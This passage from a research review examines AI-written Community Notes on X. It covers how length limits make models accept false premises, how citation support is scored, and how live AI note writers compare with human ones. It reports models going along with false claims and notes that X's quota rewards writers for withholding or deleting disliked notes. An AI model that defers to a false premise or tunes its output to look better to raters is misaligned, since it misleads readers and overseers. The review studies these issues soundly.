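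| Model | Accepted as fact, no limit | Accepted as fact, with limit | Accepted with doubt, no limit | Accepted with doubt, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 17.7% | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0% | 12.7% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 24.7% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

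On average, the length limit raised the rate of acceptance without doubt by about nine percentage points and lowered the rate of acceptance with doubt by two. Models therefore made more errors and expressed less doubt about them, although Claude and Qwen hardly changed. A general request to be brief raised acceptance without doubt by only 2.2 points.

The researchers next tried limits from 50 to 3,000 words on four of the models, together with an instruction such as "no additional commentary needed". On average, the four models accepted the false premise without expressing doubt 27% of the time at 50 words, 30% at 1,000 and 28% at 3,000, but 17% with no limit. Lack of space is unlikely to explain the difference, since 1,000 words should be enough to correct the premise. A stated length may make the request look like an order for finished text, which leads the model to write what the user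 asked for. The longest limits may also have encouraged acceptance because it is hard to write 3,000 words about an event after explaining that it never happened.

The team came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The paper also promotes two methods for restoring suppressed corrections, and a large effect makes those methods look more useful.

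These results are a reason to have a model reach its verdict before telling it about a length limit. InFact already writes its justification after reaching a verdict, and a note writer could do the same, then shorten the text in a separate step. Chen, Lin and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. Their models were also doing other tasks, whereas a fact-checker is explicitly told to look for errors.

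Both this experiment and Giskard's measured whether models left false claims uncorrected. Their brevity tests contained no true claims that a model could wrongly dispute, so they show that brevity may reduce the number of valid corrections but not whether it changes the number of false ones.

Evidence on lost details is weaker. *MDIA* (2026) reports that a medical question-answering system scored worst on answers of under 2,000 characters, at 0.47, compared with 0.68 on answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The developers attribute this to the loss of key details and now instruct the system never to cut details such as drug doses and time windows. But they didn't assign lengths at random, so the short answers may have been to different kinds of questions. The 2,000-character cutoff is also about seven times the length of a note.

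### An experiment on note length

No study appears to vary the length limit of fact-checking notes while holding everything else fixed. The argument that short notes contain fewer errors is based on biographies, descriptions and answers to questions, mostly much longer than a note, while the argument that they miss falsehoods is based on questions and writing tasks with false premises. Only individual examples, such as the France draft, show how notes lose or keep a qualification.

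An experiment to settle the matter would give one model the same posts and evidence under several limits, such as 140, 280, 560 and 5,000 characters, and under no limit. The 5,000-character limit would separate the effect of writing a short text from the effect of mentioning a limit. Some of the posts would have to be true, to test whether the model wrongly corrects accurate claims. The model would know the limit from the start in half of the trials, and in the other half it would reach a verdict first and learn the limit only when it wrote the note.

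Human graders would then record false corrections, missed falsehoods, wrong statements within otherwise right corrections, and missing qualifications that change the meaning. If each length limit were tested on different posts, researchers would need about 430 true posts per limit to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of false corrections from 10% to 5%. Using the same posts for every limit could reduce that number.

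## How can one tell whether a note is faithful to the sources it cites?

A Community Note is short enough to check line by line. Graders judge only whether the cited pages support the note, which can be faithful to those pages and still be false. Even so, graders who compare the same note with the same page can score it very differently, and grading programs also make mistakes.

### Checking one statement at a time

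Usually, a person or a program splits the text into single statements, opens every cited page, judges whether the pages support each statement, and combines the judgements into a score. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search tools by Salesforce AI Research, uses two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid shows which sources each statement cites, and the other shows which sources support it. Comparing the two shows which citations don't support their statement and which supporting sources are not cited.

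Two scores summarise the result:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their cited sources / all statements that need a source

citation precision = citations that support a statement they are attached to / all citations

Recall falls when a text makes claims that its links don't support, and precision falls when it includes links that don't support any of its claims. Most Community Notes put their links at the end, so each link counts as a citation for the whole note.

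### The kimchi note

The kimchi draft on *AI Note Writer* answers a post claiming that kimchi latches onto plastics in the gut and removes them. The note opens with a denial about humans, then says the study tested a bacterium from kimchi, *Leuconostoc mesenteroides* CBA3656, "binding polystyrene nanoplastics in lab conditions and germ-free mice". It links to a Phys.org news story and the journal article.

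The trade-press report *Kimchi-derived probiotic shows promise for nanoplastic elimination* (NutraIngredients, 2026) describes the experiments and quotes the article. In simulated intestinal fluid, the bacterium took up 57% of the plastic particles within an hour, compared with 3% for another strain from kimchi. The researchers then gave plastic particles to two groups of mice that had no gut microbes, and gave the bacterium to one group. The treated mice excreted significantly more plastic. The researchers wrote that they still had to confirm that the method works in the human gut.

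The table compares the note with this report, as if the report were its only source.

| Statement in the note | What the report contains | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The study didn't show that eating kimchi removes plastics from humans | Tests of a bacterium in fluid and in mice, and a call for further work on the human gut | By inference |
| The study tested CBA3656, a bacterium from kimchi | The same statement | Direct |
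| It tested how the bacterium binds polystyrene particles in the lab | Lab tests with plastic particles, but no mention of polystyrene | Partial |
| It tested this binding in germ-free mice | A test that measured plastic in the mice's faeces, not binding | Partial |

A grader who accepts only direct support would put citation recall at 1/4, or 25%. Accepting the inference about humans would raise it to 50%. The researchers treat the extra excretion as confirmation of the binding, and agreeing with them would raise recall to 75%. Only a source that names the plastic could raise it to 100%, which is a good reason to link to the journal article as well as a news story.

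Precision is 1/1 for all three graders, because the report supports at least one statement. If the note also linked to an unrelated recipe, precision would drop to 1/2 and recall would stay the same. Recall is therefore more informative for a note with one or two links.

Neither score reflects how much each statement matters. A missing source for "polystyrene" is harmless, but the correction depends on support for the first statement. For legal answers, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose in *Position* to score only "consequential" claims, those that could change what the user does. The equivalent for a note is to report separately whether the sources support the central correction.

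Combining separate judgements into one score can also hide a missing source. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a fact-checker that grades its own explanations out of seven. An explanation earns up to two points for identifying the errors in a claim, up to two for correcting them, and up to three for its links (one if they work, two if they are relevant, three if they fully support the explanation). Four points are enough to pass, so an explanation that earns full marks for identifying and correcting errors would pass even if all its links were dead. A rule that requires cited evidence therefore has to make support a separate condition.

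### Pages that are missing or out of date

A grader can't check a note against a cited page that won't open. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos sent 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, whose answers cited 26,266 different sources. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't collect text from 27.1% of the addresses because the pages were inaccessible, had disappeared or contained no text.

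Unavailable pages can matter more than any disagreement about the remaining ones. Suppose 27% of cited pages are unavailable and 90% of the others support their statements. The true share of supporting pages could be anywhere from 66%, if none of the missing pages supports its statement, to 93%, if all of them do. Paywalls cause the same problem when a grader can read only the abstract. A page may also change after the note appears, so the fairest test uses a copy saved when the system wrote the note.

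Newer evidence isn't always better. Eldifrawi and colleagues gave three models fresh search results for claims from AVeriTeC and looked for cases where all three contradicted the dataset's label. They attribute 57 of these cases to outdated evidence in the dataset. One is the claim that the US Surgeon General had said masks were not effective in preventing the public from catching coronavirus. The dataset labels it true, but the models called it false after reading a 2021 account of how he had discouraged mask-wearing to save supplies for health workers.

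But the original label was right. In February 2020, Surgeon General Jerome Adams tweeted that masks were not effective in preventing the general public from catching the virus. The newer account explained his advice but left out this remark, so three judges who all read it could agree and still be wrong. The dataset's own evidence for the label, a line about a "79% reduction" in certain situations, was irrelevant and didn't establish the claim either.

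### Support that requires an inference

Some statements are supported only by several pages together. In the draft about France and the USSR, the conclusion that the USSR wasn't first depends on two dates from two different pages. A program that compares each statement with one page at a time would wrongly mark this conclusion as unsupported.

However, a judge that allows inferences may accept too much. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who has lost a federal court case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. An answer could cite a genuine rule that sets a 30-day limit for civil appeals, but that rule would not apply because the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

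They propose seven labels instead of yes and no to separate such cases. A source can support a claim directly, by inference or in part. It can contradict the claim, not address it, or be out of scope, as in the appeal example. The last label, "unsettled", is for questions on which authorities conflict. They also expect judges to err both by accepting pages that are merely on topic and by rejecting legitimate inferences.

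Changing a single word can also make a true summary false. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) discuss a human-written note responding to a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had increased cancer rates. The note says that cancer rates had declined since the pandemic began, but the study it cites reported a 7.3% fall in cancer *diagnoses*. People may have seen doctors less often, so the study doesn't show that fewer people had cancer.

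### Images, video and statements of absence

Most automatic judges read only text, but many notes are about pictures. One draft on *AI Note Writer* says that an image comes from a 2016 fireball over North Carolina, not from Provincetown. The cited page can show that a dashcam recorded the 2016 fireball, but a judge would have to compare the two pictures to tell whether the post used that recording. Mistakes of this kind can spread quickly. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly said that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The note never gained approval, but people shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

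Claims that something is missing from a source are hard to check for a different reason. According to another draft, the Chinese foreign ministry's accounts of a meeting between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin "do not include the quoted withdrawal demand". A grader has to read both linked accounts in full to check this, which a program that retrieves only the most relevant passage can't do. Even a full reading would not show that Xi never made the demand, because official summaries leave things out. The draft is faithful only because its claim is limited to what the accounts contain.

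Wu and colleagues found a note that had reached Helpful status with a much weaker source. The post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note linked to an association page about heart disease in general, which didn't mention vaccines and so couldn't rule out a warning issued elsewhere. A statement from the association denying the warning would have supported the correction.

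### When the source is wrong

A support check can't catch an error that a note copies accurately from its source. For example, a caption in the NutraIngredients report on kimchi defines nanoplastics as particles less than 1 nanometre across, but the usual upper limit is 100 or 1,000 nanometres, depending on the definition. A note that repeated the caption would be faithful to the report but wrong.

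A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* reports that a detector classified about 16% of the 19,154 readable pages in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate, but two AI-written pages could easily share an error. The survey also cites a study in which 71% to 86% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. A fact-checker therefore needs a rule about which sources to trust, as well as a way to test whether they support the note.

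### Correct citations that played no part in the verdict

A citation can pass every test of whether the source supports the claim, even if the model reached its verdict from memory and found the source afterwards. Comparing the finished note with its sources cannot detect this, but Fact-Ablated Evaluation can, because it deletes the cited sentences and asks the model for a verdict again.

The links in an answer aren't a reliable record of what the model read, either. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how AI search tools mention brands, points to earlier evidence that the pages a model visits differ from those it cites. In some systems, the step that writes the answer never receives the cited pages. GitSearch, a note-writing system that Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) describe in *GITSEARCH*, first searches the web and writes a short article. A separate step, with search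 switched off, then writes the note from that article and may use only links that appear in it. Any misreading in the article can therefore pass into the note along with a genuine link.

Where a verdict came from may not matter to someone reading a single note, as long as the cited page supports it, but it matters a lot to a developer. A system that ignores its evidence will keep giving the old answer after the facts change.

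### Human graders, entailment models and LLM judges

Human graders can open links, compare pictures and notice a missing qualification, but they also disagree. Singh and colleagues had two people assess whether a model had correctly identified the information missing from a post, and their agreement was 0.79 out of a possible 1. The study has no agreement rate for whether the sources supported the notes, because in the main evaluation each of the two graders assessed notes on a different set of 50 posts.

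Its results do show that a single yes-or-no answer about a note's sources can be ambiguous. The graders said that the sources existed for 80% of the 100 notes from a plain web-search system, but that the sources directly supported the note for 89%. At least nine notes were therefore marked as supported by sources that were marked as not existing. These notes may have had one dead link and another that supported the note. Grading each link separately would have shown whether they did.

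Automatic judges come in several forms. An entailment model is a small classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. An LLM judge is a general model instructed to compare a claim with a document. A trained detector is a language model tuned specifically for that comparison.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter detector of this last type. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote an explanation and a verdict for each training example. The researchers kept an example only if the verdict matched the known label, the explanation made the right answer more likely, and the example helped with varied cases. They then trained the detector further with rewards for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untrained model to the right answer.

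They tested it on 12 sets of claims paired with documents. A claim counts as faithful if a reader would agree that it is true "according to the given doc". The table shows average macro F1 out of 100 and, where the researchers give one, their estimate of what about 1,200 judgements cost.

| Judge | Type | Macro F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Entailment model | 75.6 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 76.1 | $7.30 |
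| MiniCheck | Trained detector | 80.7 | Not given |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | LLM judge | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | LLM judge | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens | Trained detector | 86.4 | $0.10 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 have nearly equal average scores, although Si and colleagues say that FaithLens outperforms GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 sets and FaithLens on four, and they tied on one. The difference in cost is much more convincing than the difference in scores. Models released during 2026 may be better judges than any in the table.

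Earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label, so Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the test sets. Splitting claims into smaller facts changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +0.5 points. Its main benefit is showing which part of a note lacks support.

An LLM judge can also share the weaknesses of the system it grades. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want experts to confirm the judge's decisions on high-risk legal claims. The same precaution makes sense for a note about a medicine or a criminal accusation.

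### Comparing a note with its sources or with another note

Wu and colleagues score a note against its sources. Their program picks the most relevant passage from each cited page. GPT-4.1 then judges whether the evidence is relevant and, if so, whether the note represents it correctly, without exaggeration or selective framing. Only notes that pass both tests are then judged for helpfulness.

They applied this to 634 human-written health notes that had reached Helpful status. GPT-4.1 judged that 89% cited relevant evidence, but only 75% also represented it correctly. Two experts reviewed the 89 notes that GPT-4.1 said cited relevant evidence but misrepresented it, and sorted the errors into claims the source didn't support, overgeneralisations and misreadings. Because the experts looked only at notes GPT-4.1 had rejected, their review can't show how many bad notes it accepted.

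For GitSearch's automatic scores, GPT-5.2 receives the post, the AI note and a human-written Helpful note, and rates the AI note from 1 to 5 on several scales. One scale, "fact alignment", is supposed to cover whether the cited pages support the note, but GPT-5.2 has no web access, so its score is a guess based on comparing the two notes. The human note's links are little help, since GitSearch's notes included only about 5% of the links in the human notes.

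This method favours notes that resemble the human one. On posts that already had draft notes from contributors, GitSearch scored 2.81 for fact alignment, while a system that only summarises those drafts scored 2.91. Human graders, who could check the links, found direct support in 91% of GitSearch's notes but only 73% of the summaries. If the human note is wrong, an AI note also gains points for repeating its mistake.

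Singh and colleagues use the automatic scores only as a diagnostic and base their main conclusions on the human grading. Across 300 notes, the judge's helpfulness ratings correlated only moderately (0.45) with the human graders' ratings.

Comparing an AI note with a human note still helps to check whether the AI note addresses the right claim. One post about Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, consisted of the word "FIRED." The web-search system answered that the post lacked context, which is easy to support but doesn't help a reader. The human note said that Powell hadn't been fired.

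### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's errors distort the rate it reports, but simple algebra can correct for them if their frequency is known. Let *sensitivity* be the share of supported statements that the judge accepts, and *specificity* the share of unsupported statements that it rejects. The share it accepts overall is

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true),

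where "true" is the real share of supported statements. Solving for it gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct disease rates for errors in a test.

Suppose a judge accepts 85% of statements and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected share of supported statements is 0.65/0.70, or about 93%, which leaves about 7% unsupported, less than half the 15% that the judge rejects. Out of 1,000 statements, about 929 are supported and 71 are not. The judge rejects about 93 of the supported statements and 57 of the unsupported ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes.

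Those mistakes become harmful if the judge is used as a validation rule that withholds every statement it rejects. Withholding 150 statements to stop 57 unsupported ones is worthwhile only if an unsupported statement is more than 2.6 times as bad as a withheld one, by the same calculation as for the earlier rules. Sending rejected statements for a second check instead would lose fewer good ones.

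The correction depends heavily on sensitivity when most statements have support. If sensitivity were 0.95 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate would be 87%, and at 0.85 it would be 100%. With 200 statements, correction also widens the margin of sampling error from about 5 percentage points around the observed 85% to about 7 around the corrected rate, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly.

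A judge may treat human and AI notes differently, which can make one group look more faithful even when both are equally faithful. Suppose 75% of the notes in each group are faithful, and the judge accepts 90% of the faithful notes from either. If it also accepts 20% of unfaithful human notes but 50% of unfaithful AI notes, perhaps because the AI notes are more fluent, it will rate 72.5% of human notes and 80% of AI notes as faithful. Wu and colleagues found a larger gap when people and models used the same sources (75% for people and 88% for OpenAI's o3), but they don't report the judge's error rates separately for human and AI notes.

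### How often do cited sources support AI answers?

Results vary widely across recent audits, partly because the audits count different things. *DeepTRACE* covers public search tools and "deep research" agents. Rao and colleagues cite results from FACT, a framework that checks the pages behind research agents' claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examines the papers three models cited while working on unsolved biomedical questions. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* summarises a large audit by Xu and colleagues.

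| Audit | What it counted | Share with support |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepTRACE* | Citations in AI search and research answers | 40–80%, depending on the system |
| FACT, cited by Rao and colleagues | Citations from research agents and search models | 78–94% |
| Xu and colleagues, cited by *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* | 98,020 single claims | About 89% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations of real papers | 37% fully, 47% partly |
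| Wu and colleagues | 634 human-written Helpful notes on health | 75% |
| Singh and colleagues | 100 GitSearch notes on US politics | 91% |

In *OpenBioRQ*, the share of citations judged to support their claims rises from 37% to 84% when partial support counts as well as full support. The result also depends on the judge. A GLM model found that 15.9% of the papers didn't support the claim at all, while Claude Opus found 10.6%. Opus was more lenient than the GLM judge on citations from DeepSeek and Qwen but stricter on those from GLM-5.1, rejecting 65% of them compared with 57%. This could mean that the GLM judge favours a related model, but the difference is only eight of 97 citations.

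A large sample doesn't remove this uncertainty. Xu and colleagues' method classified 11% of claims as insufficiently supported. If the method had the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80 from the example above, the corrected figure would be about 1%. With a sensitivity of 0.98 and the same specificity, it would be about 12%.

The GitSearch results are the most relevant to AI note writers, and they suggest that poor support and factual error are largely separate problems. Human graders judged 99 of the 100 notes factually correct, but found that only 91 had direct support from their sources. At least eight of the nine unsupported notes were therefore correct. Withholding all nine would have prevented at most one false note, so finding a better link for each would have been preferable.

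These figures probably understate what a support check can prevent. Every post in the test already had a human-written note with Helpful status, so nearly all were presumably misleading. GitSearch therefore had few chances to "correct" a true post, which is the error a support check would most need to catch.

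## What happened when AI note writers under these rules went live on X?

Singh and colleagues' test used only misleading posts. On X, an AI writer also has to handle accurate posts, jokes and rumours that nobody can settle yet. It may skip any post, but any note it writes must be short and include a link.

### How three AI writers apply the rules

Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence and summarised how other users had reacted, in case they were treating the post as a joke. GPT-5-mini then chose between writing a note, "no note needed" and "not enough evidence". Li and Bakker prompted it to choose one of the last two when in doubt. It chose "no note needed" for 29.0% of posts, mostly because they were unlikely to mislead anyone, and "not enough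 evidence" for another 6.9%. For each of the rest, it wrote a note of under 280 characters with at least one link from the search. A program checked that the links worked and the note was short enough, and a model supplied by X screened out opinionated wording.

Human contributors later wrote notes on some of the skipped posts, which gives a rough idea of how many corrections the AI writer missed by being cautious. They wrote a note that reached Helpful status on 7.8% of the posts it had judged to need no note, and on 12.2% of those it had skipped for insufficient evidence. That is about three missed corrections for every 100 posts the system considered. Of the posts where the AI writer did submit a note, at most 15% also received a Helpful human note. Posts labelled "no note needed" were therefore less likely to receive one, but posts labelled "not enough evidence" were hardly less likely.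 The second label may often have meant that the search had failed. Human contributors wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts in this group and 73% of the posts with AI-generated content, compared with 33% of those about politics.

X's own system, the Community Writer, uses two versions of Grok, one with extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues write that either version may decline to write a note if a post needs no added context or if it can't find sufficient sources. Otherwise, each version produces up to three drafts, and the system keeps the best one from each. Other models, which the developers call rejectors, then filter these drafts. One predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, and another looks for patterns that raters have recently rejected.

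The Screenshot Rejector comes closest to the strong version of the citation rule. For posts with pictures or video, it compares a screenshot of the post with screenshots of the linked pages. If a note says that a picture is old, the linked page must show exactly the same picture. A draft that fails gets three more tries and must pass all of them. If it has probability *r* of passing each time, and the results are independent, its overall chance is

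*r* + (1 − *r*) × *r*³.

If a good draft has a 90% chance of passing one check and a bad draft has a 20% chance, retries would raise those chances to 97% and 21%. They would therefore let more good notes through while adding few bad ones. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a model that misreads a screenshot once is likely to misread it again.

The third writer, described in Alex Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, is a bot from the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists. It covers only American politics. The bot searches for published fact-checks, government data and news reports, and Claude Opus writes a note only if the evidence directly addresses the claim. Claude is banned from writing links. The bot cites only addresses that a search returned, and a program discards the note if Claude's text contains any part of a web address. Mahadevan added this ban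 because an earlier version of the bot hallucinated.

Mahadevan's rule prevents invented links, but a real search result can still be irrelevant. An earlier AI note writer by nathanpmyoung used a stricter check: Claude Sonnet 4 read the text of the linked page and judged whether it supported the note. Li and Bakker's final check tested only whether the link was valid.

### X's admission test and quotas

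A new AI writer first submits notes that nobody rates. X then examines the latest 50:

- At least 95% must have links that load.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that detects harassment and abuse.
- At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of Helpful notes on ClaimOpinion, a small model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. No more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

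These checks don't test whether a note is true, whether the linked page supports it, or whether the post needed correcting, so a writer could pass with 50 false notes if the notes were polite, on topic and linked to working pages.

The test has not excluded many writers either. Of the 65 accounts that began it, 32 published notes. Thirteen never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but didn't publish anything, and five failed on ClaimOpinion. Miller and colleagues don't list any that failed because of their links.

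After admission, a writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is

(Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes.

The main version of this calculation leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no decision. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500. A writer with 100 notes that count, of which 15 are Helpful, five are Not Helpful and 80 are undecided, has a hit rate of (15 − 5)/100, or 10%. If it had withheld the five Not Helpful notes and 20 of the undecided ones, the rate would be 15/75, or 20%, and its quota could eventually grow tenfold.

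Unlike most benchmarks, which reward guessing, this quota rewards AI note writers for abstaining when raters would dislike a note. Those aren't necessarily the cases where the note would be false.

### Li and Bakker's comparison with human notes

Li and Bakker's writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the study uses 108,169 ratings of both sets of notes. Li and Bakker don't work for X, but they thank three members of the Community Notes team for discussions and wrote an earlier paper with them.

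Raters liked the AI notes better. On the average AI note, 80% of ratings from left-leaning raters were "helpful", as were 90% from neutral raters and 73% from right-leaning raters. For human notes, the figures were 68%, 77% and 67%. Li and Bakker also modelled the ratings on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), allowing for differences between individual notes and raters. If *x* is a rater's estimated viewpoint, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right, the advantage of AI notes is

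0.104 − 0.087*x* − 0.190*x*².

The model predicts an advantage for the AI notes of about 0.10 among raters in the centre and at *x* = −0.5, but only 0.01 among strongly right-leaning raters (*x* = 0.5). The AI notes therefore appealed to most groups.

On X, 13.1% of AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this gap to timing. Human contributors can write about a post as soon as they see it, while an AI writer at the time had to wait until enough users had requested a note. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, while the median AI note received 22.

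Notes with fewer ratings get lower scores because X's program pulls every note's score towards zero, and the pull weakens as ratings increase. A simplified version multiplies a note's underlying score by *n*/(*n* + 10), where *n* is the number of ratings. A note with an underlying score of 0.50 would then get 0.34 after 22 ratings and 0.42 after 51. If the threshold for Helpful status is 0.40, the note would reach it with 51 ratings but not with 22.

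To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The table compares the results with those of other approaches.

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful status, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Helpful status, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
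| Helpful status, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Not Helpful status, all notes | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Not Helpful status, notes written within an hour of each other | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Average score from common raters | 0.21 | 0.18 |

People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post scored the AI notes higher, by a small but statistically significant margin. They rated the two notes equally in 71% of cases, the AI note higher in 16%, and the human note higher in 13%. This comparison can't show which note people read first, and the first note may have affected their opinion of the second. The most consistent difference is that raters rejected fewer AI notes. AI and human notes were about equally likely to reach Helpful status after accounting for timing.

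In Li and Bakker's data, AI notes contained 1.5 links on average and human notes 1.2. Human notes with more links received better ratings, but AI notes showed no such pattern, so adding links to a note that already has one may not help. The number of words made no significant difference to ratings in either group, but this doesn't test the length limit because X already required all the notes to be short.

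### Why raters rejected notes

Raters can give reasons for their ratings, and the reason "incorrect" is the closest thing in X's data to a count of false corrections. Purnell (2026) analysed these reasons in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that argues against heavier regulation of platforms. The study covers the 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026, and 392,451 human notes from the same period.

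The table shows how often raters gave each reason when they criticised a note. Li and Bakker's figures compare notes on the same posts and include "somewhat helpful" ratings, while Purnell's cover notes on all posts and include only "not helpful" ratings.

| Reason | AI notes, Li and Bakker | Human notes, Li and Bakker | AI notes, Purnell | Human notes, Purnell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% | 50.6% | 42.4% |
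| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% | 31.9% | 31.6% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 39.2% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% | 21.2% | 33.3% |

In Li and Bakker's study, 58.2% of favourable ratings for AI notes praised the sources, compared with 51.2% for human notes. But critical raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often.

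These percentages are shares of critical ratings, which were less common for AI notes. In Purnell's data, 31.8% of all ratings of AI notes were "not helpful", compared with 35.3% for human notes. Across all ratings, raters therefore marked AI notes "incorrect" about 10% of the time and "not needed" about 16% of the time, compared with 11% and 15% for human notes. AI notes look much worse on "not needed" partly because raters had fewer other complaints about them.

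Over-correction is still the most common complaint about AI notes. Li and Bakker found that this complaint often concerned notes on jokes, satire or opinions, even though their system checked for signs of satire before writing a note. Purnell describes a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a pop-culture joke. Another note correctly stated that a public figure was in Germany for a security conference, but the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location.

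Purnell and the study by Li and Bakker reach different conclusions about how well AI handles manipulated images. AI writers said a post contained manipulated media in 39% of their notes, compared with 13% for human writers. Purnell takes this as a sign that AI is better at detecting such media, but a system that wrongly labeled many pictures as manipulated would produce the same figures. In Li and Bakker's study, AI notes had no significant advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and their largest advantage was on health posts. The AI writer in that study had no special tools for detecting fake images.

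### AI writers across the platform

In Purnell's data, 18.0% of AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The choice of posts, rather than the quality of the notes, could explain much of this gap. AI writers choose from posts on which users have already requested notes, while human contributors write about anything, including low-profile advertising scams. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes reached Helpful status 18.0% of the time, the same rate as AI notes in Purnell's data.

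All the AI notes in Purnell's data had a link, compared with 87.8% of the human notes. Every AI note also classified its post as misleading, so none confirmed that a post was true. Purnell suggests that X's interface allows no other classification, although the developer guide lists "not misleading" as an option.

Eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible to the public each day in autumn 2025, according to CJR. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of publicly visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. There may be fewer than eight independent systems, because the Community Writer uses several accounts. A flaw in one prompt or model could therefore affect a large share of the notes readers see. Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026) describes all the AI writers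 on the platform, whereas Li and Bakker evaluate only their own.

The table shows how the Community Writer handled posts from X's four main feeds between June 2 and June 29, 2026. A post can move from a larger feed to a smaller one as requests accumulate, so it may appear in several rows.

| Feed | Posts considered | Drafts written | Notes submitted | Reached Helpful status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
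| Small | 8,613 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 (10.5%) |
| Large | 52,091 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 (7.9%) |
| XL | 96,869 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 (9.6%) |
| XXL | 116,599 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 (10.5%) |

The system wrote no draft for 19% of posts in the Small feed and 34% in the XXL feed. It held back far more after drafting, submitting only about one draft in five. It was more selective about what it submitted in the larger feeds, which explains how the share of Helpful notes could stay at 8–11% even though those feeds contain fewer misleading posts.

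Much of this caution comes from a filter that doesn't consider evidence. Before drafting anything, the system predicts whether a post will end up with a Helpful note, partly from its view count and its author's history. This step removed 83% of the XXL feed. Of all the posts on which people had written Helpful notes, 73% were in the full feed and 56% remained after filtering. The system therefore never examined the evidence on about a quarter of the feed's posts that raters thought deserved a note.

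The Community Writer also deletes notes that start to be rated poorly, sometimes after only three ratings. Deleted notes never reach Not Helpful status, so the writer's Not Helpful rate can't be compared directly with the rate for people. Miller and colleagues therefore count deletions as low-quality outcomes too.

That study's six authors all work for SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. They report ratings, views and speed, but not how many of the notes were true or how many drafts each rejector stopped.

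### Human suggestions on Grok's drafts

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors rate it and suggest changes. Grok can then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written for 10,600 posts up to May 5. The researchers are at the University of Washington, but De and co-author Martin Saveski have also published with members of X's team.

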